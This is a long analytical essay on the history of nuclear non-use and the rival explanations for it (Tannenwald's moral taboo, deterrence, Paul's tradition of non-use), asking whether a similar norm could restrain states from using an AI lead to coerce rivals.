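# The nuclear taboo as a model for a norm against coercion with advanced AI

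## Nuclear non-use since 1945 and the question it raises for AI

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since, although nearly 70,000 existed at the height of the arms race in the 1980s. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that nine states held 12,187 in January 2026. Russia and the United States own most of them, and between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on missiles at high alert.

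Many reasonable observers expected nuclear weapons to be used again after 1945. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some of the bombs would go off within ten years. *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), by the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, opens with this prediction and then describes wars that make its failure hard to explain. In several of them, a nuclear state fought an opponent that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States dropped conventional explosives equal to dozens of Hiroshima bombs on Vietnam, but lost the war without using a nuclear weapon there. The Soviet Union also accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using one. In 1991 a small nuclear weapon would have been militarily useful against Iraqi troops in open desert, where few civilians would have died, but American leaders did not use one.

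States without nuclear weapons have acted as if they did not expect a nuclear attack. China attacked American forces in Korea more than a decade before its first nuclear test. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel in 1991.

The pattern of non-use has held into late 2026. Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, but the retired Chinese colonel Zhou (2026) observes in *Russia’s grinding war in Ukraine shows the impotence of nuclear weapons* that it has not helped on the battlefield in Ukraine. The United States has been at war with Iran since February, and its aircraft were still striking Iranian missile sites in early December, according to International Business Times' *Iran Has Stepped Up Attacks in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). One possible target, a nuclear facility under Pickaxe Mountain, may lie 100 metres down, and Cook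 (2026) reports in *What a US nuclear strike on Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain could look like* that even the heaviest conventional American bombs would struggle to destroy it. Asked in October about using a nuclear weapon in the war, President Trump answered, "I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to," according to Al-Monitor's *Trump says US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). The first sentence of his answer could be a refusal on principle, while the second sounds more like a judgement about need. Much of the scholarly argument about non-use is about how to distinguish restraint on principle from a lack of need.

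### The terms of the argument

Scholars have offered two standard explanations for the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, call them rationalist (leaders feared nuclear retribution) and normative (moral constraints held leaders back). In everyday speech, people use several of this dispute's key terms loosely.

A *norm* is a shared standard of right and wrong conduct for a given kind of actor. For example, governments do not jail foreign ambassadors, and even countries with no stake in the dispute would condemn one that did.

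A *taboo* is a particularly forceful norm. People associate breaking it with danger, and they take it so much for granted that they hardly think about it. A family short of money for dinner, for example, does not consider eating the dog, even to save money. The *nuclear taboo* is the shared belief that no state may be the first to use nuclear weapons, where *first use* means using one against an opponent that has not used one. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, insists that the taboo is this belief and not the behaviour of non-use. The 81 years without nuclear use in war are therefore not enough to show that a belief about right and wrong played a part. She also calls the taboo a *bright line* norm, meaning that its boundary is so clear that everyone can tell when a state has crossed it.

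A *tradition of non-use* is weaker than a taboo, because it is a habit of restraint that reputation and self-interest keep up. A shopkeeper who gives refunds without argument may do so only because word gets around. That shopkeeper may stop in the last week before the shop closes for good, when there are no future customers to lose, without any change in their idea of right and wrong.

*Deterrence* means preventing an act by threatening harm that would outweigh the gain from it. By the later Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the other's cities, so neither stood to gain from attacking. *Coercion* means using threats or limited harm to make another state do something, or stop doing something, against its will. A government that cuts off its neighbour's gas in winter until the neighbour signs a treaty is coercing it.

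### Using, threatening and owning

A state can refrain from using a weapon but still threaten to use it, or refrain from both but still own thousands. States have practised these forms of restraint very unevenly.

Tannenwald defines use as any dropping or launching of a nuclear weapon outside a test. By this definition, no one has used a nuclear weapon since Nagasaki.

Although no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, American and Soviet leaders threatened to use them, most often in the 1940s and 1950s, and nuclear deterrence is itself a standing threat. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that using nuclear weapons or threatening to use them would "generally" be unlawful. It could not say whether either would be unlawful for a state defending itself in an extreme case, with its survival at stake.

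The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most countries to acquire nuclear weapons but lets five keep theirs until complete disarmament, which has not happened. Four other countries now own them without that permission. SIPRI finds that states are relying more heavily on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power, and it expects the world total, which has fallen since the Cold War, to start rising again. Non-use has lasted through large changes in how many nuclear weapons states own and how forcefully they talk about them.

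A government that wins a concession by threat alone has coerced its rival without "using" anything in Tannenwald's sense. A norm against AI coercion would therefore have to forbid certain threats, and states have refrained from nuclear threats much less consistently than from nuclear use. A ban on owning the technology would be even less promising, because the same AI system that could plan an attack also does accounts and designs medicines.

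### What coercion with advanced AI could look like

*Advanced AI* here means AI systems that match or exceed skilled humans at most cognitive work, including research, hacking and planning. The systems of late 2026 are part of the way there. They write complex software, solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades and carry out long tasks with little supervision, but they still fail at much ordinary professional work. In February, *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and two colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) noted that AI could forecast world events about as accurately as experts, but judged that it had not yet changed the foundations of national power.

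If one state gets well ahead in AI, its systems might find flaws in the software that runs a rival's power grid faster than the rival's engineers can repair them. The leading state could black out one region for an hour, restore power and then state its demands. Using the same capability against the rival's nuclear command would be less visible and more alarming. If the rival's leaders doubted that an order would reach their missile crews, they could no longer be sure of deterring an attack.

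AI could also give a state the ability to disarm a rival more slowly, through the development of new weapons. Pruet and colleagues ask the reader to imagine that by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, so that the decade to 2040 brings about a century's worth of advances at the old pace. Missile submarines protect a country because an enemy cannot find them, and the newest American class is meant to serve for decades. Before the last of the twelve submarines first put to sea, the science of detection would have advanced more than it would have at the old pace over their whole planned service life. The tenfold figure is an illustration, and the paper avoids predicting dates, but the example shows how a state might become able to disarm a rival without building anything that looks like a bomb.

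*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds covert influence to the list, meaning foreign interference through precisely designed operations. Such an operation might send millions of tailored messages from invented people in the weeks before a parliament votes on a treaty. Strictly speaking, this becomes coercion only when somebody threatens it or uses it to force a government to comply, since a public that never notices the manipulation has not given in to a threat. A milder tool is denying access to AI services. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, AI companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models during a dispute. A government that controlled such companies could do the same.

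The leader could base an ultimatum on any of these without having to carry out the threat or say exactly what it could do. A rival that had seen its grid fail once would probably infer what the leader had left unsaid.

### Whether a lead could be decisive

The extreme case is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that a state could impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep that position. Whether a lead is decisive depends on what everyone else has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might be far from sufficient today.

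The argument that AI could provide such an advantage is largely that AI progress could compound. Advanced AI could do AI research, so a small lead might grow large before rivals could catch up. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, two widely read essays on rapid AI progress, both explore how such a lead might become decisive.

Sceptics reply that a nuclear power would be very hard to dominate safely. The country leading in AI would have to reduce the harm it could expect from retaliation to a level it was willing to bear, and a few surviving warheads might be too many. To do that, it would have to solve several hard technical problems at once, such as finding submarines and intercepting missiles. Coates concludes, for this reason, that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not bring a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest cite this work and themselves call the whole prospect speculative.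 The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* objects instead that AI improves continuously, so there is no single threshold at which one country wins. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures and found nobody confident of predicting the outcome.

The sceptics have the stronger argument about full and permanent dominance, at least over a large nuclear power, but their case is weaker for other countries. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, the Harvard scholar Matthew Bunn (2026) lists situations in which a leader might deliberately choose to use nuclear weapons, including against a state with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally, or against one whose forces are so vulnerable that a first strike seems likely to limit the damage it can do in return. Most countries already cannot retaliate in kind, and AI that exposed submarines or disrupted command would make some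 nuclear powers vulnerable too. An AI lead could therefore be very useful for coercion long before it was decisive.

### Why a rival's fear matters

A state that expects a rival to dominate it has a reason to act early. Bunn distinguishes leaders who strike pre-emptively, because they believe an attack is already coming, from those who strike preventively, because they believe an adversary is acquiring a dangerous capability and want to stop it in time. A *preventive war* is one started to keep a rival from becoming too strong later. A state may start one because of what it expects, even if the rival has made no hostile move.

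Patell and Guest apply this to the United States, which they think has some chance of reaching powerful AI well before anyone else. In the worst outcome, which they call *trampling*, the leader uses its advantage to end another country's existence as a sovereign state. A government that feared trampling might risk even nuclear war to prevent it, and this fear could start a war even if the government were wrong about the technology. Analysts differ widely on how likely such a war is. Patell and Guest place Burdette and colleagues at the low end and, at the high end, Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

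Reassurance is therefore in the leader's own interest, because a war with a near-equal would be ruinous even for the winner. It may not need to be complete. To expect to be trampled, a rival has to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader is on course to get one, and that the leader would then choose to trample it. If a government gives each of these even odds, assuming the ones before it hold, it faces a one in eight chance of being trampled by its own estimate. If it came to believe that the leader's probability of choosing to do so was one in ten, that estimate would fall to one in forty, with no change in anyone's technology. The numbers are invented, but they show how a norm would reduce the threat rivals perceive by changing what they expect the leader to choose.

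Researchers disagree about whether nuclear history can teach us anything about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history. Critics of the comparison say that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, that it is hard to detect, and that private companies develop much of it. Hatz answers that such differences can make the comparison useful, since learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. The works she reviewed deal mostly with early attempts at control, strategy, international institutions and safety regulation. She has no heading for non-use, although it is a striking success of the nuclear age.

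The value of nuclear non-use as a precedent for AI depends on its cause. If fear of retaliation alone explains it, the precedent offers little, because a state with a decisive lead in AI would have no one to fear. If the cause was a self-interested tradition, restraint might last as long as the leading state still needed the good opinion of others. But if a norm contributed, as Tannenwald argues, and restrained political leaders even when nobody could retaliate in kind, the precedent gives some reason to take existing proposals for an AI taboo seriously and to ask whether rivals could ever trust the leading state to keep one.

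## The view that a moral taboo explains non-use

In her 1999 article and 2007 book, Tannenwald argues that the taboo is a necessary part of the explanation for non-use. She does not claim that it is the sole explanation, or even that it explains most of non-use. In her account, norms seldom determine what a government does, but they make some choices more likely and others less likely. She thinks that without this norm some state would probably have used a nuclear weapon during the Cold War.

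Her main evidence is the wars against opponents that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but she also points to two peacetime puzzles. If fear of retaliation were the only restraint, countries without nuclear weapons would live in constant fear of nuclear attack, and most of them do not. Many countries could also have built nuclear weapons and chose not to. American promises of protection may account for some of these choices, but Sweden and Switzerland had no such promise. Both had once assumed they would acquire nuclear weapons, which they saw as simply the latest military technology.

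### The features of the taboo

Since the taboo is a belief, Tannenwald looks for it in what people said about nuclear weapons, publicly and privately, in the institutions they set up and in changes of military policy. Her 2005 article lists the features that make this belief a taboo. It prohibits something, it concerns a danger to whole societies, and people expect awful or unpredictable consequences if anyone breaks it. It also has a bright line, so a government that used even one small weapon would cross it and immediately enter a new world. She also counts whether the people involved see non-use as a taboo. American leaders were already calling it one in the early 1950s, when there was hardly any tradition of non-use, and people who believe in a taboo tend to act on that belief.

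The taboo separates nuclear weapons of any size from all other weapons. In the late 1970s the United States planned to build the neutron bomb, a small weapon that releases more radiation but less blast and heat than other nuclear weapons. The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann thought that in principle it met every requirement of traditional just war theory, which the huge warheads the country already owned did not. Protesters opposed it anyway, because it would make nuclear weapons seem more usable, and President Carter shelved it.

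Unlike many taboos, the nuclear taboo does not have the full force of law. When Tannenwald wrote in 2005, no treaty explicitly banned the use of nuclear weapons, as treaties do for chemical weapons. The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion did not rule out their use by a state whose survival is at stake, and Tannenwald notes that a nuclear strike on warships at sea or on troops in an isolated place would not necessarily violate the laws of war. A 2017 treaty now bans nuclear weapons outright for the states that have joined it, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. In Tannenwald's account, weaker legal limits still matter because arms control agreements, nuclear-free zones and promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states all create settings where a government would have to defend a decision to use the bomb.

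The nuclear taboo also allows some states to own nuclear weapons. A household that observes the Hindu taboo on beef does not keep beef, but nuclear states keep warheads and train crews to launch them. Critics ask how there can be a taboo on something that governments prepare to do. Tannenwald answers that prohibitions are rarely complete at first and develop by narrowing the exceptions that people accept. By 2005, the accepted exceptions had narrowed almost to use as a last resort. She also points out that a deterrent threat has to look credible even if the leader behind it would never carry it out, and that American presidents' thinking about nuclear use was fairly independent of the military's plans. Her answer is reasonable, but if a taboo is compatible with both growing and shrinking arsenals, their size is poor evidence for or against it, and the case for the taboo depends heavily on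 what leaders said and did.

A taboo should survive a violation better than a habit does. Tannenwald argues that if one state used a nuclear weapon, others would not automatically feel free to do the same, and might respond by strengthening the ban. But she considers the nuclear taboo more fragile than, for example, the incest taboo, because any violation would be very public and the society of states is small and has few ways of containing the damage.

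### Three effects of a norm

Tannenwald distinguishes three kinds of effect that a norm can have. A *regulative* effect constrains something people would otherwise do, as a speed limit slows drivers down. The main regulative effect of the nuclear taboo is to forbid first use. In March 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told President Eisenhower and the National Security Council that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb". Dulles wanted to be free to use one, and he treated other people's disapproval as an obstacle.

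A *constitutive* effect goes deeper, because it creates the categories people think in. Checkmate, for example, exists only because of the rules of chess. Similarly, "weapons of mass destruction" became an official class only when a United Nations commission defined it in August 1948. The commission grouped atomic weapons with radioactive weapons and lethal chemical and biological ones. Other weapons were "conventional", and so acceptable by comparison. A norm can also affect how people see themselves. When asked about using small nuclear weapons against Iraq in 1991, the White House chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that". Sununu was talking about what kind of country the United States was, rather than about an obstacle, as Dulles had.

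People who focus their disapproval on one kind of weapon may pay less attention to others that do similar harm. This *permissive* effect is often unintended. In the 1991 war, American and allied forces used fuel-air explosives, whose blast military officials compared to that of a small nuclear weapon. They also destroyed Iraq's electricity and water systems, and many civilians died from disease and from lack of food, water and medical care. Tannenwald suggests that the nuclear taboo may have helped shield such methods from criticism.

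She tests the taboo against rival explanations by asking what the records of government meetings should contain under each. If only material considerations mattered, officials would have talked about targets, stocks of bombs, costs and the risk of a wider war. If a taboo mattered too, some of them would also have mentioned it, either as a belief of other people's that stood in the way or as their own conviction. She also looks at who had to justify themselves, which shifted from the few officials with doubts about using the bomb in 1945 to anyone who wanted to use one by 1991.

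### How the stigma formed

In August 1945 nuclear weapons carried no particular stigma. About 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombings. The firebombing of Tokyo in March had already killed between 80,000 and 100,000 people, and most American leaders saw the atomic bomb as continuing the same kind of war. But people could also compare the bomb to poison gas, which armies had used in the First World War but not in the Second. When reports of radiation deaths came out of Japan, the US War Department tried to play down the evidence, apparently because officials feared this comparison.

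Tannenwald describes four pathways by which the taboo then developed. In the first, which she calls *societal pressure*, citizens' groups and international organisations make a policy a public issue, spread information about it and press governments to change it. The public was fairly quiet about the bomb until the early 1950s. By then, nuclear tests in the atmosphere were scattering radioactive fallout around the world, and by July 1953 scientists had detected strontium-90, which can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products. Tests of the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, by the United States in 1954 and the Soviet Union in 1955, made people much more anxious. Fallout gave them a reason to object to nuclear weapons even if they expected no war.

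A mass movement against nuclear weapons grew, mainly in North America, Western Europe and Japan. It included the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in Britain, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy in the United States and Pugwash, an international group of scientists. Protesters marched, bought newspaper advertisements and sailed boats into test zones. From April 1957 the physician and humanitarian Albert Schweitzer broadcast appeals against testing. By the mid-1950s most Americans polled opposed using nuclear weapons first, well before most of their leaders did.

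In Tannenwald's view, one of the disarmament movement's main achievements was to change how people saw nuclear weapons, from very large explosives to something closer to chemical or biological weapons. Tannenwald said in a 2010 interview that there was no disarmament to speak of until the end of the Cold War, but that the movement had made it impossible to think of the bomb as just another weapon.

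*Normative power politics*, her second pathway, is the use of moral argument to discredit a rival's best weapon. The Soviet Union had a larger conventional army than the United States, which relied more heavily on nuclear weapons, so a ban on using them would have weakened the Americans more. The Soviet government regularly proposed such a ban in the 1940s and 1950s while it was building its own nuclear weapons. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council launched the Stockholm petition to ban the bomb, and 500 million people signed it. Chinese leaders supported the petition, hoping to discourage a nuclear attack during the Korean War. Both superpowers came to feel they had to join disarmament talks to keep their moral standing, and even cynical talks gave opponents of the bomb a platform.

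Some *individual decision-makers* restrained nuclear policy out of conscience or because they doubted that the weapons were useful. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered a halt to atomic attacks and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he gave custody of the bombs to a new civilian commission rather than to the armed forces. In the 1960s Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk quietly let it be known that they would never advise a president to use nuclear weapons first, although NATO's official strategy depended on the threat to do so. Such a norm depends partly on who happens to be in office. Tannenwald thinks that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all.

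The remaining pathway is *iterated behaviour*, or repetition. Each crisis that passes without nuclear use makes the next use harder to justify, whatever the original reasons for restraint were. After the Korean War, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff worried about this kind of precedent and asked for a clearer decision on whether nuclear weapons would be available to them in future wars. Repetition makes Tannenwald's theory less purely moral than it first appears, because the early restraint that later becomes an obligation can come from fear, a shortage of bombs or luck.

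### Washington's attempt to make the bomb ordinary

After taking office in January 1953, the Eisenhower administration tried to establish the opposite norm. Small nuclear weapons for the battlefield were becoming available and looked cheaper than large armies. Threats to use them would also be more believable if the public regarded them as ordinary weapons. Some officials expected the norm to take hold without much effort. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could lay their hands on them.

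On 31 March 1953 Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. In October the administration adopted a policy that nuclear weapons would be as available for use as other munitions, and in December 1954 NATO officially accepted that it might use them first against a conventional Soviet attack. At a press conference in March 1955, which Tannenwald quotes in her book, Eisenhower argued for using nuclear weapons "exactly as you would use a bullet". The same year the United States issued its first formal statement defending the legality of nuclear use.

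Much of this campaign was an argument about morality. Dulles wanted to break down what he called a false distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons, and he reminded the public that Allied bombers had destroyed German cities without nuclear weapons. In an October 1957 article, he wrote that newer weapons need not cause vast destruction, in effect claiming that they were no longer weapons of mass destruction. Western governments also kept peace groups under surveillance and suppressed information about the dangers of radiation.

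By the late 1950s Eisenhower and Dulles admitted that the campaign had failed. Dulles said in May 1957 that if the United States used nuclear weapons in a local war, the world would see it as a ruthless military power, as it had seen Germany. Eisenhower estimated in 1958 that two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed the administration's nuclear policy. That year, under public pressure, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended nuclear testing. Eisenhower and Dulles had concluded that they could not ignore people who thought nuclear use was wrong, though neither had come to share that view and Dulles still expected opinion to change one day.

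### From stigma to rules

Non-nuclear states in Africa and Asia then proposed the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the prohibition of the use of nuclear and thermo-nuclear weapons*, which passed on 24 November 1961 by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions. The Assembly declared that any state that used nuclear weapons would be committing "a crime against mankind and civilization". It reasoned that a nuclear war would be a war against mankind in general, because its effects would reach peoples who had no part in it. The United States, Britain, France and most of their NATO allies voted against the declaration, while the Soviet Union voted for it.

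The UN General Assembly's *1063rd Plenary Meeting* (1961) records the losing side's arguments against the declaration. The American delegate, Arthur Dean, rejected the claim that nuclear use violated the UN Charter, which does not specify what weapons a victim of aggression may use in self-defence. He also objected that the declaration provided no safeguards against a state that ignored it. Canada's delegate added that states at war had broken every earlier declaration against a particular type of weapon. The declaration was not legally binding, but Tannenwald argues that having the issue on the agenda forced the nuclear powers to defend their policies and show some progress on arms control.

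Binding limits came slowly. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere in 1963. The United States accepted its first legal restriction on nuclear use through a 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-free zone. In 1974 it gave up a programme to use nuclear explosions for industrial purposes. The programme had technical and environmental problems, but the strategist Thomas Schelling thought the decisive argument against it was that it would get the world used to nuclear explosions. In 1978 the nuclear powers promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

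Tannenwald divides this history at the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Before the crisis, the taboo was tentative and competed with the idea that the bomb was an ordinary weapon. Afterwards, governments increasingly built it into agreements and institutions, a process that a chapter of Tannenwald's book dates from 1960 to 1989. Senior American officials first complained of a taboo about eight years after Hiroshima. They admitted that they could not remove it after 13 years, and the Latin American treaty came after 22.

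### Morality, fear and propaganda

The taboo appeared before mutual deterrence, so a superpower stalemate cannot have created it. Dulles and Eisenhower were already complaining about the taboo in 1953, when the United States had nearly 1,200 bombs and was not yet vulnerable to serious Soviet retaliation. The Soviet Union did not become able to devastate the United States until the late 1950s, and in Tannenwald's account the resulting stalemate contributed to the taboo only from the 1960s.

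Fear may still have played a large part. European allies opposed nuclear use more strongly than Americans did because they expected to be the battlefield, and fallout made people everywhere afraid for their own health. Tannenwald accepts that public opposition mixed fear with moral revulsion, and that self-interest became a primary reason the taboo grew stronger once each superpower could inflict unacceptable damage on the other. Her chronology is good evidence that mutual deterrence came too late to start the taboo, but it doesn't show how much of the early opposition was moral.

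A more cynical reply is that officials adopted moral language for propaganda. The 1961 vote seems to support this. The Soviet Union had begun a new series of nuclear tests on 1 September, and by Dean's count it had carried out about fifty by the time it voted to call nuclear use a crime. Dean told the Assembly that Soviet leaders openly intended to use nuclear weapons whenever they judged it necessary, and that they were already using the declaration as propaganda. Tannenwald does not dispute that Soviet leaders had selfish motives, but she argues that their propaganda worked because Western protesters, developing countries and UN bodies were saying similar things for their own reasons. Without them, Washington could have dismissed the propaganda much more easily.

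Her better evidence comes from private meetings in which Eisenhower and Dulles discussed the taboo with their advisers as a nuisance they wanted to be rid of. Part of what Dulles said in March 1953 stayed classified until 1996. Officials who were only pretending that a taboo existed would have had no reason to complain about it in secret. These records are strong evidence that both men believed other people held the taboo, though not that they held it themselves. Even if they were merely protecting America's reputation, as a sceptic could say, that reputation was at risk largely because many people thought nuclear use was wrong. In 1957 Dulles gave the example of Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, who he thought objected to nuclear weapons out of deep religious feeling.

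*Nuclear Shibboleths* argues that scholars of norms treat them as fixed structures and overlook how people contest them. This criticism doesn't fit well with Tannenwald's account of the 1950s, which mostly describes people contesting the taboo. It applies better to the idea that later leaders took the taboo for granted, although she warned in 2005 that new small nuclear weapons, and loose talk about their usefulness, could weaken it.

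Most of Tannenwald's evidence is American, which limits how well her theory generalises to other countries. She concedes that norms may restrain an open democracy, where public opinion can influence policy, more easily than a dictatorship. She has much less evidence of what Soviet leaders believed, and can say with confidence only that they favoured restraint out of prudence. She suggests that some governments may respect the taboo only because others hold it.

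If Tannenwald is right, people would have to build a stigma against AI coercion, because the power of the technology would not create one automatically. Protesters, weaker states and a self-interested Soviet Union built the nuclear stigma, and the United States, then the strongest state, worked against them for years. A state with a lead in AI might resist for the same reason, since the norm would forbid it to use an advantage it had just gained. Opponents of the bomb also had time, because nuclear weapons spread slowly, and fallout showed people the danger in peacetime. It is not clear that opponents of AI coercion would have as much time or such visible evidence.

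## The views that self-interest explains non-use: deterrence, reputation and convention

A government can go decades without using its nuclear weapons even if nobody in it thinks using them would be wrong. Its leaders may fear retaliation, see no worthwhile target, worry about losing allies, or want other states to keep holding back too. Scholars who explain non-use by motives like these disagree about which matters most, and so about how long restraint would last if leaders no longer feared retaliation.

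### Fear of retaliation and lack of need

According to the oldest explanation, nuclear states have not attacked one another because each expected a nuclear attack in return. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, whom *Nuclear Shibboleths* quotes, thought this so plain that "complicated calculations are not required" to see it. He believed that even the possibility of retaliation would deter a state. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union held back during the Cuban missile crisis because each was vulnerable to the other. The article grants that a taboo almost certainly exists, but argues that national interest and domestic politics have influenced decisions about nuclear use far more than morality has. It describes relying on a taboo to prevent nuclear use in future as dangerous.

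Deterrence theorists disagree about what makes the threat of retaliation work. *Nuclear Shibboleths* separates the harm retaliation would do from its credibility, which depends on how likely the other side thinks retaliation is. In the 1950s Eisenhower threatened "massive retaliation" against aggressors. The damage would have been enormous, but critics thought the policy would leave the United States to choose between surrender and suicide in a crisis, so an enemy might not believe the threat.

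Smaller, more precise weapons make nuclear use more likely if leaders have been restrained by the harm a nuclear war would do, but less likely if non-use depends on credible threats, because an enemy would find a threat to use such weapons easier to believe. The American B61-12 bomb can explode with a force of 0.3 kilotons, about a fiftieth of the Hiroshima bomb's, and may land within five metres of its target. By one estimate that *Nuclear Shibboleths* cites, an American attack on China's missile silos with Minuteman III missiles would kill three to four million people, and precise weapons might reduce that to as few as 700.

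Fear of a direct nuclear reply cannot explain restraint towards countries that have no nuclear weapons. People who favour a self-interested explanation point to other risks. The country may have a nuclear ally that could retaliate for it, as China had in the Soviet Union during the Korean War. A small strike might also grow into a large war that neither side wanted. Weiner (2023) cites Schelling's description of deterrence as "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader's threat to start a war that would destroy their own country is hard to believe, but a threat to start a conflict that might get out of hand is more credible. The same danger of escalation gives that leader a reason not to fire even one small nuclear weapon.

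The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative American think tank, disputes the assumption that any nuclear war would become all-out war. It calls limited nuclear war unfamiliar but "not improbable". A leader persuaded by this would have one less reason for restraint, even if the think tank is wrong.

Allies can also give a state a self-interested reason not to use nuclear weapons. On 30 November 1950, with Chinese armies advancing in Korea, President Truman told reporters that use of the atomic bomb was under active consideration and that commanders in the field would decide whether to use it. Pauly (2010), in *Containing the Atom*, notes that this was untrue, but the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to plead with Truman not to use the bomb. Britain had troops in Korea and had helped to develop the weapon. If Truman had ignored the plea, he would have risked losing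 help he needed.

Finally, nuclear weapons may not have been very useful. Guerrillas in a forest are a poor target for them, and conventional bombs can destroy most bridges and airfields without poisoning the surrounding land. Wilson, in *The Myth of Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that destroying cities has rarely changed the outcome of a war, and that attacks on civilians often backfire. He intends this as a criticism of deterrence, since a threat to do something indecisive should not frighten anyone much. But his argument also offers a reason for non-use without relying on deterrence or moral restraint. Valentine, in a University of Chicago dissertation, similarly finds deterrence, taboo and tradition all inadequate, and argues that whether people expect nuclear use to be decisive best explains who advocates it.

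One weakness of the argument from low usefulness is that governments partly chose how much they would need nuclear weapons. Schelling (2005) describes in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, how Defense Secretary Robert McNamara began a campaign in 1962 to build up expensive conventional forces in NATO because the Kennedy administration did not want to rely on nuclear ones. Soviet officials denied throughout the 1960s that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet the Soviet Union spent heavily on aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless in a war that was bound to become nuclear. Schelling regards these investments as arms control that neither side acknowledged. When later leaders had a good conventional alternative, it was sometimes because earlier leaders had already decided to avoid nuclear weapons.

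Some sceptics reject the taboo altogether, as Clifton Sherrill did in his 2017 article *The Myth of the Nuclear Taboo*. Others say that the taboo has never been properly tested, because no nuclear state has had to choose between using its weapons and letting an invader destroy it. They are right that no state has faced that choice, but a taboo may not have to survive it to be real, since most people who believe that killing is wrong would make an exception to save their own lives. The political scientist John Mueller has argued that even deterrence had little to do with the long peace between the great powers, because industrial countries had been losing their appetite for major war since the First World War. Tannenwald replies that Mueller's argument leaves out the many smaller wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states, which are her main evidence.

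### How much was luck

McNamara himself came to think that luck had been decisive. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *The Extortionist's Doctrine* reports that he said in the documentary *The Fog of War* that the United States had come within a "hair's breadth" of war with the Soviet Union three times. He said that Kennedy and Khrushchev were both rational, and that only luck saved the world in the Cuban missile crisis. General Lee Butler, who once commanded America's strategic nuclear forces, described the two governments' exchanges as "a dialogue of the blind with the deaf". If leaders misread each other that badly, the peaceful outcome is weaker evidence that deterrence works than it seems.

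A long record of non-use can prove little, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. If the chance of nuclear use had been one percent in every year since 1945, the chance of 81 years without any would still have been 44 percent. At two percent a year, it would have been about 19 percent. The record makes a very high annual risk hard to believe, but it is consistent with a risk that few people would knowingly accept.

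Luck can also spare leaders from having to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In the summer of 1950, North Korean forces had pushed American and South Korean troops back to a small area around the port of Pusan. The landing at Inchon in September rescued them, so nobody found out what Truman would have done if they had faced destruction. Schelling allows that sixty years of non-use might be "stunning good fortune" rather than an achievement, and Tannenwald concedes that luck played some part.

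Luck better explains why accidents and misunderstandings did not lead to war than why governments deliberately held back. An officer may happen to doubt a false alarm, but a government that fights for years and loses without using its most powerful weapon has repeatedly chosen not to use it, and its reasons still need explaining.

### Paul's tradition of non-use

T. V. Paul (2010), in *Taboo or tradition*, tries to explain these deliberate choices with something stronger than deterrence and weaker than a taboo. He sees much merit in Tannenwald's case studies but finds it far-fetched to credit non-use largely to a taboo. He argues that a taboo by its nature forbids people to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states have written strategies for nuclear use and considered it in many crises.

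Paul argues that the physical effects of a nuclear attack are so horrendous that a state that caused them would damage its reputation. Leaders who foresee this deter themselves, even when the victim could not retaliate, and their repeated restraint becomes a tradition. In his view, this tradition only partly explains the absence of nuclear attacks on non-nuclear states.

A bad reputation can do a state practical harm. Allies might close their bases to the attacker, trading partners might impose sanctions, and frightened neighbours might start building nuclear weapons of their own. The attack could also set a precedent. If the United States used a nuclear weapon in a regional war, Russia or China could do the same in a later one and point to the American example. *Nuclear Shibboleths* describes a state that holds back for this reason as "self-deterred", because the state fears that nuclear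 use will become normal in future crises.

The tradition may also affect the weaker side. In an earlier article, *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts*, Paul considered its role in limited wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Egypt and Syria, for example, attacked Israel in 1973 although Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons. If a non-nuclear state expects its opponent not to use nuclear weapons, attacking looks less dangerous, so the tradition might make some conventional wars more likely.

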